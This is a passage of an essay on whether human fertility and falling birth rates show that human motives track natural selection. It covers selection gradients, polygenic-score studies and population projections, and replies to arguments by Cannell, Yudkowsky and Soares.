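Of these motives, men's pursuit of wealth and status is still the most clearly linked to having children. In several rich countries the link is at least moderately strong at the extremes of income, largely because higher-earning men are more likely to become fathers at all. Among women the link is newer and generally weaker, and in some countries more educated women still have fewer children. Sex leads to far fewer births wherever people use reliable contraception, and parents' ambition for their children now seems to leave them with fewer descendants.

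The income results give some support to Cannell, who claims only that human motives serve reproduction on the whole. But they don't suggest that people use their wealth to have as many descendants as possible. The richest men in Kolk's later cohorts could have supported far more than two or three children, and the Uppsala records suggest that each extra child would have raised their fitness.

A stronger link between income and fertility also doesn't necessarily mean that wealth is leading to more births. The Dutch total fertility rate fell from 1.80 in 2010 to 1.49 in 2022. Births fell among people with high incomes, but they fell faster among people with low incomes, so the gap in births between the two groups widened.

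## Natural selection measured in living populations

In the Netherlands, people with high incomes now have more children than people with low incomes, but this alone doesn't show that the population is evolving, because income depends on upbringing, luck and the economy as well as on genes. Selection occurs only if people with different alleles leave different numbers of surviving children. Researchers have found many such differences, nearly all of them small, in church registers, health surveys and the DNA of hundreds of thousands of volunteers.

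### The opportunity for selection

People sometimes argue that medicine ended human evolution, because almost everyone now lives long enough to reproduce. But selection can act on births as well as deaths. In 1958 the geneticist James Crow proposed a measure of how much room it has, which biologists now call the opportunity for selection. It is the variance in relative fitness. If W is a person's number of surviving children and W̄ is the average, then:

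I = Var(W) / W̄²

If everyone had exactly two surviving children, I would be zero and no allele could gain share through selection. Now imagine a population in which 20 per cent of adults have no children, 15 per cent have one, 35 per cent have two, 20 per cent have three and 10 per cent have four. The average is 1.85 and the variance is 1.53, so I is 0.45. Deaths before adulthood add to this. If s is the share of newborns who reach adulthood and I_f is the figure for adults alone, the total is:

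I = (1 − s)/s + I_f/s

If half of all newborns died young, the opportunity for selection, I, would be 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If only 2 per cent did, it would be 0.02 + 0.46 = 0.48. In this example, better survival removes three-quarters of the opportunity for selection, and differences in births account for nearly all of what remains. Much of that comes from childlessness, since the figure among parents alone would be 0.16.

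Biological fitness in rich countries depends mostly on how many children people have. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* explains that as child mortality fell, evolutionary researchers began to use family size and childlessness as stand-ins for fitness.

The opportunity for selection is only an upper limit. If family size depended purely on luck, it could be large without any trait changing. Common alleles seem to explain little of the real variation in family size. Sanjak, Sidorenko and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans*, estimated that they account for about 6 per cent of the variation in women's relative number of children and 3 per cent in men's.

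### Selection on measured traits

In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold proposed a way to measure selection on a trait such as height. It uses regression, which finds the curve that best predicts relative fitness, w, from the trait:

w = a + βz + ½γz²

Here z is the person's distance from the average in standard deviations. For a trait such as height, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The slope, β, is the selection gradient. If β is 0.05, people one standard deviation above average have about 5 per cent more children than average. The coefficient γ describes the bend in the curve. If γ is negative, people at the extremes tend to have fewer children than a straight line would predict. Biologists call this stabilising selection when people somewhere in the middle have the most children.

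Sanjak's team applied the method to 217,728 women and 158,638 men in UK Biobank, a database of about half a million British volunteers. The gradient for education was −0.061 in women and −0.009 in men. At an average of 1.8 children per woman, a woman one standard deviation above average in education would have about 0.11 fewer children. Shorter women and taller men had more children (the gradient for height was −0.028 in women and 0.022 in men), but very short and very tall people of both sexes had fewer. The gradients were generally weaker than those biologists have measured in other species.

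In *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009) predicted a similar mixture of slow changes in Framingham, Massachusetts, where a study of heart disease began in 1948. They combined the selection gradients for women there with estimates of how much of the variation in each trait was genetic. By their estimate, selection would make the women's descendants slightly shorter and heavier, with lower cholesterol and blood pressure. It would also lengthen their reproductive years, through earlier first births and later menopause.

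A gradient doesn't show that the trait caused the difference in fitness. When Sanjak and colleagues adjusted for women's age at first birth, the gradient for education became positive. More educated women had fewer children overall because they started later, but among late starters, those with more education tended to have more children. The importance of an early start also varies between groups. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* gives a gradient for age at first birth of −0.30 among women with only primary education and −0.14 among women with tertiary education.

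A gradient also cannot predict evolution unless differences in the trait are partly genetic. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that goes with genetic differences in one population at one time. Even a heritable trait may not evolve as its gradient predicts. In UK Biobank, taller men had more children, but men with more alleles for tallness did not clearly have more. Something else that goes with height, such as a healthy childhood, may explain the extra children. If so, selection on men would not change how common the alleles for height are.

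### Earlier births on Île aux Coudres

The strongest evidence for a genetic response comes from Île aux Coudres, a small island in the St Lawrence River in Quebec. Thirty families settled there between 1720 and 1773, and their descendants mostly married one another. Church registers recorded their births, marriages and deaths. Couples did not practise birth control, and differences in wealth, education and religion were small. Milot, Mayer and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for evolution in response to natural selection in a contemporary human*, studied 572 women who married between 1800 and 1939.

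The average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over that period, and women who started earlier had more children who survived to 15. The researchers used the whole family tree to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. If genes affect the age at first birth, aunts and nieces or distant cousins should resemble one another in proportion to their relatedness, even when they grew up in different homes. From these resemblances, they estimated that the heritability of age at first birth was 0.55 and that genetic change had lowered it by about three years. They estimated a probability of less than 1 per cent that chance changes in allele frequency would produce so large a trend.

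Better food could also have led to earlier first births, since well-fed girls mature earlier, but it should have improved child survival too, and child survival on the island did not improve. The evidence for genetic change is weaker in a stricter sample of 363 women, which excludes families with unusually long gaps between births because they may have lived elsewhere for a time. In that sample, the estimated genetic fall in age at first birth was 1.7 years, and the probability of a trend that large by chance was about 6 per cent. Both estimates of heritability, 0.55 and 0.30, are also far above the average of 0.11 for other populations. Some genetic change seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

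On Île aux Coudres, an inherited tendency that gained share also seems to have helped the population grow. Pelletier, Pigeon and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population*, found that age at first birth explained about 16 per cent of the variation in how much individuals contributed to population growth over 108 years. They attributed at least a third of that to genes. Share and numbers can also move in opposite directions, as TekhneMakre's imaginary gene A shows.

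Strong selection does not always have this result. *Divergent selection on, but no genetic conflict over, female and male timing* describes a Finnish population in which selection also favoured early births, and in which the genetic link between early births and fitness was strong. Yet over 350 years, or up to 12 generations, people continued to have their first child in their mid to late twenties, probably because couples could not marry until they had enough to live on. If so, custom and poverty affected behaviour more than any genetic change did.

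### From traits to polygenic scores

Family trees as complete as the island's are rare, so most recent studies use DNA. Researchers first compare the genomes of many people to find alleles that are slightly more common among those with, for example, more schooling. They weight each allele by the strength of the association. A person's polygenic score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the number of copies the person carries. If one allele has a weight of 0.02 and another −0.01, someone with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.03. Real scores are sums of hundreds of thousands of such terms.

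The score makes the change due to selection easy to estimate. Under the same theory as Price's equation, the expected change in the average score from parents to children equals the covariance between the score and relative fitness. If researchers express the score in standard deviations, this covariance equals the slope from a regression of relative fitness on the score.

Beauchamp, in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, used this method on 3,416 women and 2,571 men of European descent, born between 1931 and 1953. Women and men with higher scores for education had fewer children. The change in the score was equivalent to about one week less schooling per generation, which he scaled up to about a month and a half because existing scores capture only some of the relevant alleles. He found no clear selection on the scores for body mass index,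 height, schizophrenia, cholesterol or blood sugar.

### A conversion from Iceland

In a much larger study, *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used a nearly complete national genealogy to count the children of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. The table shows how the number of children translates into an expected change in the next generation's average score for education.

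| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Change in number of children per standard deviation of score | −0.084 | −0.054 |
| Average number of children | 2.84 | 2.73 |
| Change in relative fitness | −3.0% | −2.0% |
| Contribution to the next generation's average score, in standard deviations | −0.015 | −0.010 |

The last row is half of the row above it because each parent passes on half of their DNA. The effects for mothers and fathers together lower the average score by about 0.025 standard deviations per generation. A person with the median score in the parents' generation would be at about the 51st percentile of the children's. The score accounts for only 3.7 per cent of the variation in schooling, so a difference of one standard deviation is associated with about 0.7 years of school, and a difference of 0.025 with about six days. This is close to Beauchamp's estimate of a week.

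Kong and colleagues also checked the prediction against the scores of people born at different times. Parents with high scores have their children later, which slightly speeds up the decline. Taking this into account, they expected the average score to fall by 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Among people born from 1940 onwards, it fell by 0.012, a difference within the margin of error.

Environmental change has been much faster. The fall in the score alone would reduce the average result on an intelligence test by about 0.04 points per decade. If all the other alleles that affect education followed the same trend, the reduction would be about 0.3 points. Yet test results rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times the larger estimate, according to an analysis the researchers cite. Most explanations of the rise involve changes in society and technology, since allele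 frequencies could not have changed enough.

In Iceland, the selection against high scores came entirely through early births. When the researchers left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger, the score had no relation to family size. Women with high scores had fewer children in their twenties, but made up for this after 30.

Time spent in education did not fully explain the result. Women who left school after the compulsory ten years still had fewer children if their scores were high. Men with more schooling had slightly more children than men with the same score, but men with high scores had fewer children than men with the same schooling. Correlations between status and family size in modern countries are therefore an unreliable guide to selection, because an achievement and the alleles associated with it can correlate with family size in opposite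 directions.

### Which people the selection acts on

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, extended the method to 33 polygenic scores and nearly 350,000 people in UK Biobank. They found significant selection on 23 of them. In general, people whose scores predicted higher earnings, more education or better health had fewer children. Selection favoured a higher risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for example. They found a similar pattern in the previous generation by counting their subjects' brothers and sisters.

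Selection was typically several times as strong in the poorest households as in the richest, and it was also stronger among people who lived without a partner. Controlling for age at first birth again made a large difference, reversing the direction of selection for 18 of the 33 scores.

Their explanation builds on Becker's point that high earners lose more pay by staying at home with a child. But a higher wage also makes children easier to afford. In their model, the loss of pay matters more to people on low incomes and to single parents, while the two effects roughly balance for people on high incomes. Alleles associated with higher earning power would then reduce births mainly among poorer people, which matches the data. Actual educational attainment, a crude measure of earning power, explained about a quarter of the selection on a typical score.

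The researchers also considered whether the scores reflected differences in how much people want children. Their model predicts that such differences would affect births most among people with high earning power, but selection was weakest among people with high incomes. This is a reason to doubt that the alleles spread mainly by making carriers want children more. However, that inference depends on the model, and support for the model's predictions is mixed. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* tested them and found stronger selection among low-income and unmarried parents, as predicted, but not among less educated or younger ones.

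### Childlessness, sex and older selection

Polygenic scores mostly use common alleles, each with a tiny effect. In 2022 Eugene Gardner and colleagues looked instead at rare variants that damage important genes. People in UK Biobank who carried more of these variants had fewer children, mostly because more of them were childless, and the effect was stronger in men. The researchers suggested that the variants affect thinking and behaviour in ways that make it harder for men to find a partner. They estimated that reduced reproduction might account for about a fifth of the selection against variants that disable one copy of a gene. Even so, the variants explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in childlessness.

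In *Polygenic signals of sex differences in selection in humans from the UK*, Ruzicka, Holman and Connallon (2022) analysed about 250,000 people and found signs across the genome that some variants affect survival and reproduction differently in men and women. Selection on one sex can therefore partly cancel selection on the other.

The evidence on whether selection acts on sexual motives is hard to interpret. *Life without sex* reports that having no sexual partners is partly heritable and that the alleles associated with it are also associated with having fewer children. Among people in general, however, alleles associated with having more partners do not tend to be associated with having more children. This is unsurprising where people use contraception, although having no partners at all still usually prevents parenthood.

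In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues searched for common alleles associated with family size or childlessness in 785,604 people of European ancestry. They found them in 43 regions of the genome, several of which affect puberty, hormones or menopause. One region contains the FADS genes, which help the body make certain fats that plant foods lack. DNA from ancient skeletons shows that selection has favoured an allele there for thousands of years, and the new data suggest that selection still favours it.

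Mills and Mathieson (2022), in *The challenge of detecting recent natural selection in human populations*, explain that most studies of past selection can detect changes over thousands of years, whereas large databases of living people allow researchers to look for selection over decades. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared 8,433 ancient people from western Eurasia with 6,510 living ones and inferred selection at hundreds of places in the genome. The polygenic score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years, or 0.003 standard deviations per generation. The score for education in Iceland has recently been falling about nine times as fast. Short-term trends can be much faster than long-term ones because selection that keeps changing direction partly reverses its earlier effects.

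Modern medicine may also weaken selection against infertility, since fertility treatment allows some people to pass on alleles that would once have left them childless. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* uses a model to predict a rapid rise in biological childlessness as a result. A rise is plausible, but its predicted speed depends on assumed mutation rates and effects that nobody has measured well.

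### The limits of the scores

Studies of volunteers can hide selection because volunteers differ from the general population. People who joined UK Biobank were healthier than average. If people with low education scores and large families are less likely to take part, the link between scores and births will be too weak in the sample. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui gave more weight to underrepresented groups, and the estimated effects rose by an average of 48 per cent. Death causes a similar problem in samples of older people. Beauchamp left out the cohort born from 1924 to 1930 because only 69 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men had lived until 2008, the last year the study collected DNA. In that cohort, women with more schooling had fewer children, but among the women who had given DNA, those with more schooling had more children.

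Another problem is population structure, meaning that allele frequencies differ between regions and ancestral groups. Suppose people in the north of a country are taller because they eat better, and an allele that has no effect on height happens to be more common there. A careless analysis will wrongly link the allele to height. Many such errors, each too small to notice, can add up in a score. Earlier studies had reported strong signs that selection made northern Europeans taller than southern ones. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, found that these signs became much weaker when they used estimates of the alleles' effects from a more uniform British sample.

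Scores can also capture family environment. Parents who carry alleles associated with schooling may read more to their children and live near better schools, so their children inherit both the alleles and the advantages. *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept* argues that, for this and other reasons, an association between a score and births doesn't establish that selection is changing the ability the score is named after. Tests of that ability also favour skills learned in formal education. The criticism is sound, but it applies more to what the alleles do than to whether they are becoming rarer. If carriers have fewer children, the alleles become rarer even if they affect schooling only through the family.

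None of these results justifies ranking groups of people. Nearly all the large studies cover people of European ancestry, and Mikhailova (2023), in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, lists the scarcity of research on other populations among the main sources of error. Scores developed in one ancestry usually predict much less well in others. Many alleles in a score are only markers for nearby alleles that affect the trait, and a good marker in one population can be a poor one in another. A difference between two groups' average scores may therefore reflect ancestry, environment or markers that work poorly in one of the groups. Higher fitness also doesn't mean that a trait is better, and the same allele could become more common in one society and less common in another.

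### What selection implies about present motives

Some people have more children than others partly because of heritable traits, so selection can still change human motives. Age at first birth probably depends in part on what people want, such as a longer education or an early family. In UK Biobank, alleles associated with an earlier first birth were strongly associated with having more children. If the wish for an early family is heritable, it could slowly become more common.

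This doesn't mean that the average person's motives serve fitness well, because selection depends on differences between people, whatever the average. The opportunity for selection is 0.25 in a population where half the women have nine children and half have three, and also in one where half have three and half have one. If all the children survive, the first population triples each generation, while the second roughly replaces itself. If every woman had exactly one child, there would be no selection on births, even though each generation would be half the size of the last.

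The gradients are some evidence against the idea that people adjust their behaviour to maximise fitness. Many women who wait until their thirties to have children could probably have had more by starting at 22, and most of them know this. Cannell can accept this, because he expects individuals to deviate from fitness-maximising behaviour in different directions. But in these studies many people deviate in the same direction, by postponing parenthood, so their deviations don't cancel out.

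## Whether falling fertility undoes the record

When many people postpone parenthood or decide against it, national birth rates fall. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's total fertility rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a rate of 5 for 1950. If births stay below replacement for long enough, the population that Cannell cites as a sign of success will shrink.

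### Current fertility and the projected peak

Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people* (2026) reports UN figures showing that fertility is below 2.1 births per woman in 131 of 237 countries and territories, with 68 per cent of the world's people. In nearly a fifth of countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, it is below 1.4. The world population still grew by 69 million in the year to October 2025, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). The UN attributes 79 per cent of the growth it expects by 2054 to the momentum of past growth. It projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slow decline to 10.2 billion by 2100.

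The UN has lowered its population projections several times. According to the data site Voronoi, in 2019 the UN projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. In 2022 it projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 it moved the peak to 2084. A decade ago the UN estimated a 30 per cent chance that growth would end this century, and it now estimates 80 per cent. It may have to lower its projections again, because it assumes that fertility will recover slightly in countries where women average fewer than two children.

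Two economists expect a much earlier peak than the UN does. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. A projection in The Lancet, quoted in *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026), falls between theirs and the UN's, at 9.73 billion in 2064. Its range of 8.84 to 10.9 billion includes both.

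Worldwide, replacement fertility is higher than 2.1, because more girls die young in poor countries and some countries have a surplus of boys. The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* estimates that women need 2.08 births to have one daughter, and that 94 per cent of girls survive to childbearing age. Dividing 2.08 by 0.94 gives a replacement rate of 2.21, slightly below the UN's figure for global fertility.

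Small corrections to the data can therefore change whether global fertility is estimated to be below replacement. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. That is about 1.2 per cent of the world's births, enough to lower the global rate from 2.25 to 2.22. Fernández-Villaverde dated the fall below replacement to 2023 in an interview for Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, and to 2025 in his article *The Luxury of Children* (2026). Fertility is clearly falling, though the exact year it crossed replacement is uncertain.

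Some of the fall may be temporary. The total fertility rate drops while women are postponing births, even if they eventually have just as many. If the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the rate is about 10 per cent lower than the number of children women eventually have, so a rate of 1.4 would correspond to about 1.56 children per woman. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound for this reason, but not much more without a large change in society.

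Births per woman have more than halved since 1950, but absolute fitness has fallen less, because more children now survive. If 70 per cent of girls reached childbearing age in 1950, the net reproduction rate was 5 / 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.7. Today it is about 2.25 / 2.08 × 0.94 = 1.02, a fall of 40 per cent. A rate near one was normal for most of human history, when the population barely grew, so by this measure the average person today does about as well as foragers did over the long run. People do much worse in countries where fertility is below 1.4.

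### Population after 2100

Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, extended an earlier set of UN projections beyond 2100. They divided each country's population by age and sex, and applied birth and death rates to each group in five-year steps. They assumed that after 2100 every country's fertility would gradually move towards a single rate of their choosing, and that life expectancy would rise to 100.

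If that rate is 1.4, the world population falls to 1 billion in 2370, and births fall to a million a year by 2495, compared with about 135 million in 2022. If it is 1.2, the population falls to 1 billion in 2340 and halves again in the next 40 years, almost as fast as it doubled in the middle of the twentieth century. Raising life expectancy to 120 makes little difference, since the extra years come after people have finished having children.

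The eventual size of the population depends heavily on when fertility recovers, if it does. If fertility starts to return to replacement in 2125, the population eventually settles at about 8 billion. If the recovery starts in 2175, it could settle at only 2 to 4 billion, depending on how low fertility has fallen by then. With a fertility rate of 1.66 before the recovery, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7 per cent smaller, and a delay of 30 years makes it 19 per cent smaller. A return to replacement stops the decline, but restoring the lost numbers would take a period of fertility above replacement.

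Spears and colleagues stress that these are scenarios and not predictions, but they think long-lasting low fertility is plausible. In 27 countries, women born since 1950 have ended their childbearing years with an average of fewer than 1.9 children, and the average has not since returned to 2 in any of them. Postponed births cannot explain this, because the average counts all the children these women had. Spears and colleagues also cite an estimate by the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková of a 90 per cent chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300. The record of the 27 countries is useful evidence about the next few decades but much weaker evidence about 2300, because it covers little more than one generation of mothers.

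### From eight billion to ten million

A simpler calculation gives a sense of the speed. If every woman has f children and replacement is 2.1, each generation is f/2.1 times the size of the one before. After g generations, a population of 8 billion numbers:

N = 8 billion × (f / 2.1)^g

At a lasting rate of 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last. The table takes a generation as 30 years.

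| Children per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last | Years from 8 billion to 1 billion | Years from 8 billion to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 405 | 1,300 |
| 1.66 | 79% | 265 | 850 |
| 1.4 | 67% | 155 | 495 |
| 1.2 | 57% | 110 | 360 |

If fertility were 1.4 births per woman, the population would fall to 1 billion in about 2180 under the simple formula, nearly two centuries earlier than in the scenario of Spears and colleagues. The dates differ because the formula assumes that fertility falls to 1.4 immediately and that the population has no momentum. In their model, the population keeps growing for decades, and fertility approaches its final rate slowly.

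The last column assumes that every society keeps the same fertility for 12 to 43 generations, but the world rate has more than halved in under three, so the column is not a forecast. In the early 1960s, there were about 3 billion people and the population was growing by 2 per cent a year. Extrapolating that growth would have given 60 trillion people after 500 years, or about 400,000 for every square kilometre of land. A constant fertility of 1.4 would leave a single couple after about 1,600 years. Long before then, land would be abundant, governments would have had centuries to respond, and groups with larger families, whether for inherited or cultural reasons, would make up more of the population.

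Even if the population did fall to ten million, it would still meet Cannell's low standard for success.

### Whether technology widens the gap

In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite falling birth rates, and how rarely people try to maximise their offspring, against the claim that humans are aligned with natural selection. They argue that the things people care about diverged from reproductive fitness only recently in evolutionary terms, and that new technology will widen the gap. Whenever a technology has offered people more of what they like, such as tasty food or sex without pregnancy, people have accepted it, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect that more technology would lead people to make even fewer copies of their genes.

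They extend this to the few people who do seem to want to spread their genes, suggesting that some may mainly enjoy beating the competition. If children without DNA became common, such people might compete to have the most of them. Similarly, an AI that valued friendliness only as people value genetic fitness might eventually invent its own equivalent of birth control and pursue something that no human would recognise as friendliness.

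Cannell replies that a future collapse is not evidence until it happens. He also gives little weight to what people now say they will want in the future, since opinions from about 1900 would have been a poor guide to 2023.

He is right that a projected fall in population cannot count as a failure that has already happened. Some projections from the last decade were wrong by hundreds of millions of people. But the fall in births is already in the historical record, which he says should decide the matter. Populations have also already peaked in 63 countries and territories, which hold 28 per cent of the world's people. Because of population momentum, world population will be one of the last measures to reflect the fall in births.

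Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case about the future than about the past. Vaccines and clean water also gave people something they wanted, living children, which led to billions more copies of human genes. The tendency to adopt technologies that give people what they want can therefore raise or lower fitness, depending on what the technology provides. But since nearly all children now survive in most countries, better medicine can add little more to population growth, while there is no obvious limit to the pleasures that don't involve having children. Fertility treatment increases births, but mostly among people who already want a child.

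The evidence about what people aim at doesn't depend on falling births. Even in the early 1960s, when the population was growing faster than ever, few people were trying to maximise their offspring. Sperm banks have to pay donors, and would still have to if birth rates recovered.

### What past growth still counts for

Whether low fertility undoes the record depends on what one measures. Low fertility cannot reduce the total number of gene copies humans have ever made. Spears and colleagues put the number of people born so far at about 120 billion. In their scenarios without a recovery, only about 26 billion more births follow, so about four-fifths of all people who will ever live would already have been born.

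By this measure, the population boom has been an enormous success. A population of five million with 40 births a year per 1,000 people would have 200,000 births a year, so it would take 675 years to match the 135 million births of 2022. Even if the world population later fell to a few million and stayed there, the centuries of high numbers would have added more gene copies than tens of thousands of years of foraging.

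Past growth would also remain evidence that people's motives served reproduction in the conditions of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, even if a decline followed. But the growth would then be a poor guide to what the same motives do in rich, urban societies with reliable contraception, where most of Cannell's critics expect them to serve reproduction poorly.

### Means and family size

Falling births are harder to blame on hardship because even the richest people usually don't have large families. In several rich countries, men with higher incomes now have more children than poorer men, but usually only two or three. Cannell mentions Elon Musk, who seems likely to have unusually high fitness without consciously aiming for it. His case shows that wealth can still lead to many children, but it is unusual.

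Fernández-Villaverde argues in *The Luxury of Children* that the old pattern, in which richer and more educated people have fewer children, is increasingly reversed. He and Norrick find that recent declines have come mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. In Mexico, for example, fertility fell from about seven children per woman in 1970 to 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. The reversal isn't complete, since women still have four or more children on average in Chad, Niger, Somalia and other very poor countries.

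According to The Free Press, demographers assumed for decades that fertility would settle at a little over two children per woman. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in an economy that would push it back to 2.1. They separated each country's fertility since 1950 into a component shared by the whole world and a country-specific trend. The country-specific trend was downward in 219 of 236 cases, with no sign of levelling off. They found that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern, and suggest instead that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes have large effects. If half the women in a generation each have one child fewer, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

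They call this explanation a conjecture, and it is very broad, since "modern life" includes schools, careers, cities and contraception. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests that birth control, spreading with long delays, may explain more than they allow. India is a useful test of explanations based on careers. Spears and colleagues note that its fertility has fallen to 2.0 children per woman, although women there still have children young and few have paid work. They think parents may want to have fewer children and invest more in each.

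Money alone has not reversed the fertility decline in Singapore, where Aris reports that fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. The government has committed almost 7 billion Singapore dollars to marriage and parenthood incentives for 2026. The UN says that people in shrinking populations often have fewer children than they want. Low fertility is therefore not simply a sign that people have lost interest in children. But the people best able to overcome the obstacles to having children still have few, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human motives as a whole adjust to keep fitness high.

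### Danger to the species

Measuring success by current growth leads to a different conclusion from measuring it by the total number of copies. The population is still growing by about 0.8 per cent a year, but if the main projections are right, growth should reach zero within 30 to 60 years and then turn negative. By this measure, humans are succeeding now but will start to fail when the population peaks, even though there will then be more people than ever.

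A shrinking population is not necessarily in danger of extinction. If a recovery began in 2175 and left 2 billion people, humans would be about as numerous as in the 1920s, when the species was not considered at risk of dying out. Fertility that stays below replacement forever does lead to extinction, but that argument depends mostly on the assumption that fertility never recovers. Even at a rate of 1.2 children per woman, people would have more than three centuries to raise it before the population fell to ten million.

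Low fertility can affect every continent at once, but it is reversible while there are still young adults. A country with few women of childbearing age will keep shrinking for decades even if each has more children, but people whose grandparents had small families can still have larger ones.

### Shares of a smaller gene pool

A uniform fall in births, like a uniform rise, would not change any allele's share of the gene pool. So someone who measures evolutionary success by that share cannot cite a uniform fall as a failure, any more than Cannell can cite growth as a success.

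Real declines differ between countries. The UN expects that by 2054 the population will fall by 14 per cent in countries that have already peaked, rise by 5 per cent in countries that will peak by then, and rise by 38 per cent in the rest, where 62 per cent of people now live. If an allele with no effect on reproduction had a frequency of 20 per cent in this last group of countries and 10 per cent everywhere else, its worldwide frequency would rise from about 16 to 17 per cent in 30 years, only because of where its carriers live.

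## Whether inherited differences in fertility will reverse the decline

Fertility differs between families within a country, and children from large families may have large families themselves. Suppose half the women have three children and the other half have one, an average of two. Three-quarters of the next generation then come from the larger families. If every daughter had as many children as her mother, the average would rise to 2.5 in the next generation and to 2.8 in the one after. Some researchers expect a weaker version of this process to end the fall in births. They may be right if children resemble their parents closely enough and nothing else keeps pushing fertility down.

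### Why theory predicts a heritability near zero

In theory, genes should explain very little of the variation in family size. An allele that gave its carriers 10 per cent more surviving children than other people would spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 96 generations, or 2,600 years. Once nearly everyone carried it, it would no longer explain differences in family size. Selection removes genetic variation fastest from the traits that most affect fitness, and few traits affect it more than the number of children. Mills and Tropf (2015) trace this expectation to Fisher's theorem and say in *The Biodemography of Fertility* that it is one reason researchers long neglected the genetics of family size.

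A new environment can raise heritability, because alleles that made no difference before may begin to matter. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, give the example of an allele that keeps the body from retaining extra salt. It was neutral in Africa but spread rapidly once people moved to cooler places, where retaining salt was harmful.

Contraception may have had a similar effect on the desire for children. Jeff Kaufman suggests in *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023) that this desire made little difference to family size when sex usually led to children, so selection mostly favoured a strong desire for sex. Now that couples can have sex without having children, any alleles that strengthen the desire for children should spread. In 1996 the demographer Richard Udry proposed more broadly that inherited differences matter more when people are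 freer to choose. Where custom dictates when to marry and how many children to have, a woman who adores infants may have as many children as one who dislikes them.

### Estimates from relatives and from DNA

In 1930 Fisher calculated that a British aristocratic woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had had. A mother and daughter share half their DNA, so he doubled the figure and estimated a heritability of about 0.4. He also found an effect of 0.11 for each additional child the grandmother had had. If daughters had copied the size of the family they grew up in, the grandmother's effect should have been only 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.04. Genes would produce an effect about half as large as the mother's, which matched what he found, so Fisher concluded that the inheritance was almost entirely biological.

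Anything else that families pass down, such as an estate or a religion, could produce the same pattern. The figure also depends on which families are in the sample. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes early work on the British upper classes. That work found a correlation of 0.21 among 1,000 mothers and daughters from titled families whose marriages had lasted at least 15 years. The correlation was only 0.04 among 4,418 pairs from a wider mix of upper-class families, with a looser rule about marriage.

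Twins offer a better way to separate genes from upbringing. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share about half, but both kinds grow up together. Doubling the difference between their correlations therefore gives a rough estimate of heritability. Among Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959, the correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical twins and 0.13 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.34. A fuller model gave about 0.30.

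Denmark's twin records go back to people born in 1870, so they also show how the heritability of fertility changed. Hans-Peter Kohler and two colleagues found that among women it was close to zero before the demographic transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. According to Mills and Tropf, it then fell back towards zero before rising again among people who reached adulthood with the contraceptive pill. A study of 100,000 pairs of siblings born between 1810 and 1870 in the Dutch province of Zeeland also found a rise as the transition began. The rise was greatest among women in towns and in places with a liberal religious climate, as Udry's idea predicts. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* reports higher estimates in decades when people had fewer children, but these estimates rely on ordinary siblings and parents, so they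 may partly reflect upbringing.

Fertility was substantially heritable in some populations before the demographic transition. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* cites high heritability estimates for women's fertility in pre-industrial Finland, but a low one of about 0.07 for lifetime reproductive success in alpine villages in Tyrol. Twin studies of fertility have particular problems. They leave out only children, and because the tendency to have fraternal twins is partly genetic, fraternal twins may carry more alleles for high fertility than other people.

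A newer method uses unrelated people instead of twins. Researchers compare the DNA of thousands of people and test whether those who share slightly more alleles also have more similar numbers of children. Tropf, Stulp and colleagues applied this method to British and Dutch women in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (2015). They attributed 10 per cent of the variation in number of children to common alleles, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

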